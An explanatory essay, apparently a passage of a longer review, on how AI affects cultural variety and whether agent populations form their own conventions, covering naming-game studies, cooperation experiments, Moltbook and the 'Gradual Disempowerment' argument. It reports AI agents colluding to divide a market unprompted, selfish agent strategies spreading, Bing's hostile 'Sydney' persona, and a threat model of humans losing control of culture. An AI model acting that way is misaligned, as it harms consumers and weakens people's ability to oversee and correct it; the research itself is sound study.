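Alberto Acerbi, who studied how ChatGPT retells stories, doubts that culture will become uniform. In the *Nature* feature, he points to globalisation, during which the number of languages has fallen but new cultures have kept appearing on a small scale. The feature adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their writing for a machine's.

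No study appears to have counted new local cultures before and after chatbots became common, so the first claim rests on the historical comparison. The comparison is reasonable, since films and television also reached most of the world without making everyone alike. 刘 reports that Zhivar Sourati and others respond that earlier technologies mostly carried what people had made, while generative AI changes the content itself. The gains and losses may also differ in size. A new online community might have a few hundred words of its own, while an entire grammar and vocabulary are lost when a language dies out. A good test would follow many communities, including some that use AI heavily and some that hardly use it, and measure how varied each one is and how much they differ from each other.

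There is more evidence on whether people avoid what sounds like AI. In biology, variety lasts when selection favours whatever is rare, and people create the same kind of selection when they drop a word because everyone uses it. The decline of "delve" suggests that people do this, but only with features they recognise as signs of AI. Avoiding a word also doesn't create variety if everyone replaces it with the same alternative. The Reddit and abstract data end in November 2024, only months after "delve" began to decline in abstracts, so they can't show whether avoidance has since slowed the loss of variety.

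Turnover among common words is slight evidence that cultural variety is resilient. Bentley and colleagues counted how many new words entered the list of the most common ones each year. If people copy each other at random, this number grows in proportion to the list's length raised to the power of 0.86. A higher exponent suggests conformity. In the abstracts, the exponent fell from 1.15 before 2023 to 0.97 afterwards, while turnover rose sharply. Authors may be dropping words that have become too familiar, but turnover would also increase if newer models used different words more often. The later figure is based on only two years of data.

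*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) offers a more unusual defence. It accepts that AI makes knowledge within each field more uniform, but argues that uniform knowledge is easier to combine with knowledge from other fields, much as standard screw threads make parts easier for inventors to combine, and that such combinations are a major source of new ideas. The argument holds only if the fields stay different from each other, and the paper says the benefit depends on how people use AI.

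### Restoring variety

The simplest way to make a model's writing more varied is to make its choice of words more random. Wenger and Kenett tried this, and according to Dolan the models began to write nonsense. Like mutations, random changes add variety whether or not they improve the writing.

Giving part of the work to a person is more effective. Li and colleagues put people into one role in chains that AI otherwise ran, with these results:

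| What people did | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.21 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Made the plan | 0.36 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

Comments from human reviewers made almost no difference to variety, because the AI revisers kept the plot. A human plan recovered perhaps half of the variety that the all-AI chains lacked, and readers rated those stories about as highly as the all-AI ones. Revision by people added the most variety but may have made the stories less creative, with an average rating of 4.54. This suggests deciding what happens in a story before asking a chatbot for help with it.

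Better prompts may help too. 刘 describes work at Meta and MIT in which a model identifies the kind of task and then chooses a prompt that encourages variety, such as asking for several solutions to an algebra problem. Users can also describe their style or cultural background. In the values-survey study, naming a country usually brought OpenAI's models closer to its people's answers. The rewriting experiments by Sourati and colleagues used neutral instructions, so they don't show how much variety would survive if writers asked a model to keep their voice. But Li and colleagues cite research in which new content appeared more slowly in collections of AI texts than in human ones, even with prompts meant to increase variety.

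Developers could train models on text that better reflects the diversity of real people. Sourati's group has called for this, according to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. Such text would help models represent more styles, but they may not use those styles by default, because later training on people's ratings tends to make a model's answers less varied.

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a method called DARLING, which deals with that stage directly by rewarding answers for both quality and variety. In a simplified example, a model can end a story in two ways, and raters give the first ending 1.0 and the second 0.9. Training on ratings alone would eventually make the model use the first almost every time. Suppose instead that the reward is the rating multiplied by the share of the model's stories that end differently. If the first ending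 has a share *p*, its reward is 1 − *p*, and the second ending's reward is 0.9*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.53, so the model keeps using both endings, and the average rating falls only from 1.0 to 0.95. Because each user usually sees one answer, a model that varies its answers gives different people different ones.

Customers are unlikely to demand such training, because it would make their answers slightly worse on average and they don't see the thousands of similar answers that other people get.

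## Whether AI systems form their own norms and whether culture would still serve people

An AI model trained for millions of users often also powers AI agents, which can post, buy and negotiate on a user's behalf. These agents increasingly deal with one another. If they develop shared norms, part of culture will pass between machines without any person learning it.

### How agents agree on a name

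Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether AI agents can form a convention that nobody planned. They used the naming game, in which players try to pick the same name for something. Each population had 24 copies of one language model. At each step, a program paired two agents at random and showed them the same ten letters in different orders. Each agent picked a letter without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds, including both players' choices and the agent's score. It didn't mention a wider group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the population.

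Matches were rare at first, but agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and usually dropped one that had failed. Once a letter got slightly ahead by chance, it produced more matches, so more agents kept it. With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed.

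The result is a convention, like driving on one side of the road, and it lasts because an agent that breaks it loses points. No agent punished another for using the wrong letter, so the experiment doesn't show that agents enforce norms.

### A bias that agents did not start with

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A, because each agent already preferred it. In other cases, the preference appeared only after agents had interacted. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. They chose M 48.7% of the time after one round and 56.3% after two. Populations agreed on M far more often than on Q.

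Most of this bias came from how agents responded to failing twice. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. If these two figures had been equal, about 51% of agents would have chosen M after two rounds. M's small lead then grew because agents kept meeting partners who used it. A developer who tested agents one at a time, with no history, would not have found this bias.

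### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement and added agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that began with Q switched to M without any committed agents. In general, the letter that populations tended to choose on their own was harder to replace.

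The range partly reflects differences in the tests. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, compared with five for the others, so they had less experience of the old convention to outweigh. For the other models, the change had to happen within 30 rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so it is unclear how a mixture would behave.

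### Conventions without a human language

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people coordinate, so their agreement may come partly from that text. This can't explain the results of Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, because their agents were small neural networks that started with random settings and had no training in human language. In each round, two agents saw the same scene, such as three patches of colour. The speaker used one of 100 meaningless symbols to indicate one of the patches, and the listener guessed which one. Both then adjusted their settings. In the main version, listeners also learned to use the speaker's symbol themselves.

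With ten agents and the colour scenes, the results were:

| How the agents learned | Correct guesses | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| All speak and listen, and listeners imitate speakers | 99% | 93% |
| All speak and listen, without imitation | 99.5% | 76% |
| Half only speak and half only listen | 97% | 6% |

When roles were fixed, listeners learned each speaker's private code, which worked almost as well. A shared language emerged when agents had to use what they had heard. Newcomers also learned shared languages more easily. They needed fewer than 5,000 rounds to learn the languages formed with the strongest imitation, compared with about 10,000 for those formed without it, partly because the shared languages had fewer symbols.

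### Cooperation over generations of agents

Every player gains by following a naming convention, but cooperation often requires an agent to give something up. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a game in which each agent starts with 10 units. In each round, one member of a pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. If every donor gives half, the group's total rises by a quarter in the first round. But a donor who gives nothing ends up with more, unless later partners give less in response. Partners could do this because donors received information about the recipient's reputation. After each game, the top-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies.

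Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. These models are old, and the cause of the changes is uncertain. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats a caution from Vallinder and Hughes that selection may not be responsible. A model might write a slightly more generous strategy each time it reads earlier advice, regardless of which agents survive, which would make cooperation an attractor for the model. The 2026 study therefore added a condition without selection to its own experiment. If a trait spreads just as much in that condition, selection can't be the explanation.

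*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three games, some under instructions to be collective and others to be selfish, and then turned them into code. The researchers simulated 512 users, each of whom had an assistant with a particular model and attitude, either collective or selfish. Users sometimes compared themselves with a random peer, and were more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude if the peer was doing better. When assistants played in groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly.

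One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it, and the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5 from their own contribution, so contributing leaves them 0.5 worse off. In a group of 64, they get back only 0.03, which leaves them 0.97 worse off. The assistants were anonymous and couldn't communicate, which removed most of the ways people keep each other cooperative. The users also did the selecting, so a bad norm among agents could result from people sensibly copying whatever worked for their neighbours.

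Cooperation among agents can also harm people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which competing agents divided a market between themselves without being told to. In related work, curbing this collusion required strict outside enforcement.

### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, announce that humanity was obsolete and invent a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how later evidence undermined the impression that the agents had done this on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let people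 post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. The software behind most agents activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li's measure divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours, which have the same average, give more than 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

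Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% counted as autonomous, 55% as influenced by people, and 30% as somewhere in between. None of six viral phenomena clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts, which posted within a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments.

A shutdown of about 44 hours provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents to Moltbook by hand afterwards. Agents with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners told them what to post. An unreliable computer could also make an agent's timing irregular. Signs of human direction in the text, such as promotional language, showed no relation to timing.

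A regular schedule is also weak evidence of independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and topics. An agent that preaches every four hours may be doing so because its file tells it to preach. Lee, Bu and colleagues conclude that public posts alone cannot show how much agents decide for themselves. Li's percentages are therefore rough estimates, but the evidence is good enough to reject the most dramatic episodes as examples of a culture that machines created by themselves.

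### Whether agents learned from each other

Even if people started most of the trends, agents could still have picked up habits from one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this in the site's first weeks. They measured how similar posts were using a program that represents each post's meaning as a list of numbers. If agents learned from votes, their next posts should have become more like their popular posts and less like their unpopular ones. The change was no greater than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it. No group of agents stayed influential for long.

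These tests would detect a change in what agents generally write about, but they could miss a single borrowed phrase or rule. A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), did find differences between communities. It covered 100 days of activity and concentrated on 42 of the site's forums. The forums' vocabularies grew further apart. Posts became clearly more alike within 12 forums and clearly less alike within eight. But agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to each other. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the forum they joined (a similarity score of 0.47) than to a randomly chosen one (0.34).

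Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums developed their own character because suitable agents joined and stayed, rather than because agents adapted. This "attraction" concerns where agents go, unlike cultural attraction in Sperber's theory, which concerns how individuals rebuild ideas. The evidence that suitable agents joined is hard to interpret, because any model that posts in a forum about cybersecurity will probably write about cybersecurity. The evidence that they stayed is statistically clear, but the difference is small. Agents whose posts fitted the forum stayed 3.7 weeks on average, compared with 3.4 for the others. Posts that fitted also got more votes, but by the study's formula, a rise of 0.1 in similarity goes with only about a 3% rise in one plus the score.

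Agents probably adapted in the naming game but not on Moltbook because the game gave them a reason to match each other and a record of what had worked. Most Moltbook agents had no comparable goal, and reports differ on how much they remembered. *When Agents Talk* describes a memory file that carries information between sessions, while Li, Han and colleagues saw no sign that agents remembered their own past in any detail. Agents with shared tasks and good memories might therefore develop conventions quickly.

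A platform's owner can also affect how likely agents are to form shared habits. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). It could influence agents' habits there by changing how the site ranks posts or what agents can remember.

Habits that form among agents could affect people too. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate. They add that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many that act together. A company with thousands of agents could act as a committed minority without persuading anyone to join it.

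### The argument that culture could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of culture, the economy and the state without any AI system rebelling. Their argument about culture has six steps:

1. Culture serves people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this. Cultural evolution favours whatever spreads, and some ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses.
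2. People keep culture useful partly on purpose, through teaching, criticism and moderation. They also do so without trying, because ideas need people to carry them. Good recipes and fair ways of settling quarrels help the groups that use them, while a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.
3. AI could replace people in producing, passing on and selecting culture. The printing press changed how ideas spread, but people still had to write and read the books. AI is cheaper than human writers and more patient than human friends, so there is strong pressure to use it.
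4. As ideas come to depend less on people, this protection weakens. Selection would start to favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on. AI could also find harmful but appealing ideas faster than societies learn to resist them.
5. People can't count on markets or governments to correct this, because AI would weaken human influence there as well, and power in one area helps to gain power in the others.
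6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to steer their culture, even if each AI system does what its user or developer asks.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in human extinction, but they also describe a milder outcome in which human culture as a whole flourishes and is still marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

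A simple calculation shows how the protection could weaken. Suppose each copy of a harmless idea leads on average to 1.2 new copies, but a certain idea does so much harm that the people who hold it pass it on only half as often. If people do all the passing on, each copy leads to 0.6 new ones and the idea dies out. Now suppose machines do a share *q* of the passing on and the harm doesn't affect them. Each copy then leads to:

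1.2 × [0.5(1 − *q*) + *q*] = 0.6 + 0.6*q*

This is greater than 1 when *q* is more than two thirds, and the idea would then spread even though it harmed people just as much as before. At lower values of *q*, the idea would still die out, and an observer might conclude that machines had made no difference.

The paper's closest thing to a real example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney was spread mostly by people who found it entertaining or alarming, so the case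 doesn't show that such a pattern can spread without them.

### Whether people's choices are enough

A strong objection at present is that people choose which AI systems to use and will abandon those that serve them badly. Even Moltbook's agents ran only because people set them up and paid for the computing. While that is true, any culture the agents develop must at least leave their owners willing to pay. The more extreme outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore depend on its economic argument, in which AI systems come to control resources of their own.

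The milder outcome doesn't require this. Kulveit and colleagues reply that individual choice becomes less free as more of social life runs through AI, because anyone who opts out is cut off from the rest. They also note that culture shapes what people want, so people's satisfaction with a culture doesn't prove that it serves them well. This reply is reasonable but hard to test, since one could use it to discount any preference people express. It is more convincing when people regret a habit, as many do with social media, than when only a critic disapproves of it.

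### Whether developers can correct course

Developers can also change their systems when something goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent Sydney-like behaviour. Even imperfect correction can be enough. In the calculation above, when machines do 90% of the transmission, each copy of the harmful idea leads to 1.14 new ones. If developers made their systems drop the idea one time in seven, that figure would fall below 1 and the idea would die out.

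But developers must first notice the harm and then be willing to act. Sydney was easy to notice because it insulted people. Tests of single agents with no history would have missed the preference for M over Q in the naming game, and they could miss a harmful preference in the same way. A company that corrects a popular fault, such as flattery, may also lose customers to competitors. Governments could require all companies to act, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to decide which ideas AI may spread would be harder for citizens to control. This is a good reason to limit such powers, but not to reject all regulation. A rule that companies must test groups of agents, for example, would give the state little say over ideas.

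### Whether culture ever protected its members

Harmful customs have existed throughout recorded history, which raises the question of how much protection there is to lose. Foot-binding, for example, crippled girls for generations without destroying the society that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was always imperfect and claim only that it set an outer limit, because a custom could not last if it destroyed everyone who followed it.

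That limit was probably too loose to help most people. A custom can harm some members of a society indefinitely if others benefit from it and keep it going. Going by the estimates from New Guinea, competition between groups is also too slow to have protected many people within their lifetimes.

A custom that depends on people can end because they refuse to continue it or because they die out, and refusal works much faster. Chinese families gave up foot-binding within a few decades once they could agree to stop together, and the custom had no other way to continue. If machines can keep a practice going after people have turned against it, people can no longer end it just by refusing to take part. For example, a ministry's AI agents might keep using a category with each other after officials had stopped believing in it. The argument is therefore more plausible for rules and procedures, which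 machines can apply on their own, than for songs or jokes, which need an audience.

### Measuring the change

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of widely read or watched material is made mainly by AI, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and how the ways culture spreads are changing. They also want tests of whether models can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies. These measures would show how much machines take part in culture, but not whether culture serves people well, which it could do even if machines produced most of it.

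A more direct test would measure whether an idea's effects on people still influence its spread. Researchers could take health tips with known benefits and compare how well those benefits predict which tips people pass on and which tips agents pass on. In the earlier calculation, the harm lowers the number of new copies by 0.6 when people do all the sharing, but by only 0.06 when machines do 90% of it. If real data showed a similar steady fall as machines did more of the sharing, that would be good evidence that the constraint is weakening. If agents favoured the helpful tips as strongly as people do, that would count against the argument, at least for health advice.

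Experiments could also measure whether people can still change a convention that agents have adopted. Researchers could repeat the naming game with people and agents in the same population, let them agree on a name, and then ask the people to switch. They could measure what share of people is needed to get the agents to switch too, and whether that share rises as newer models replace older ones. On real platforms, researchers could measure how long agents continue a practice after their owners say they no longer want it. This would require the owners' instructions as well as the agents' posts, but the public Moltbook data include only the posts.
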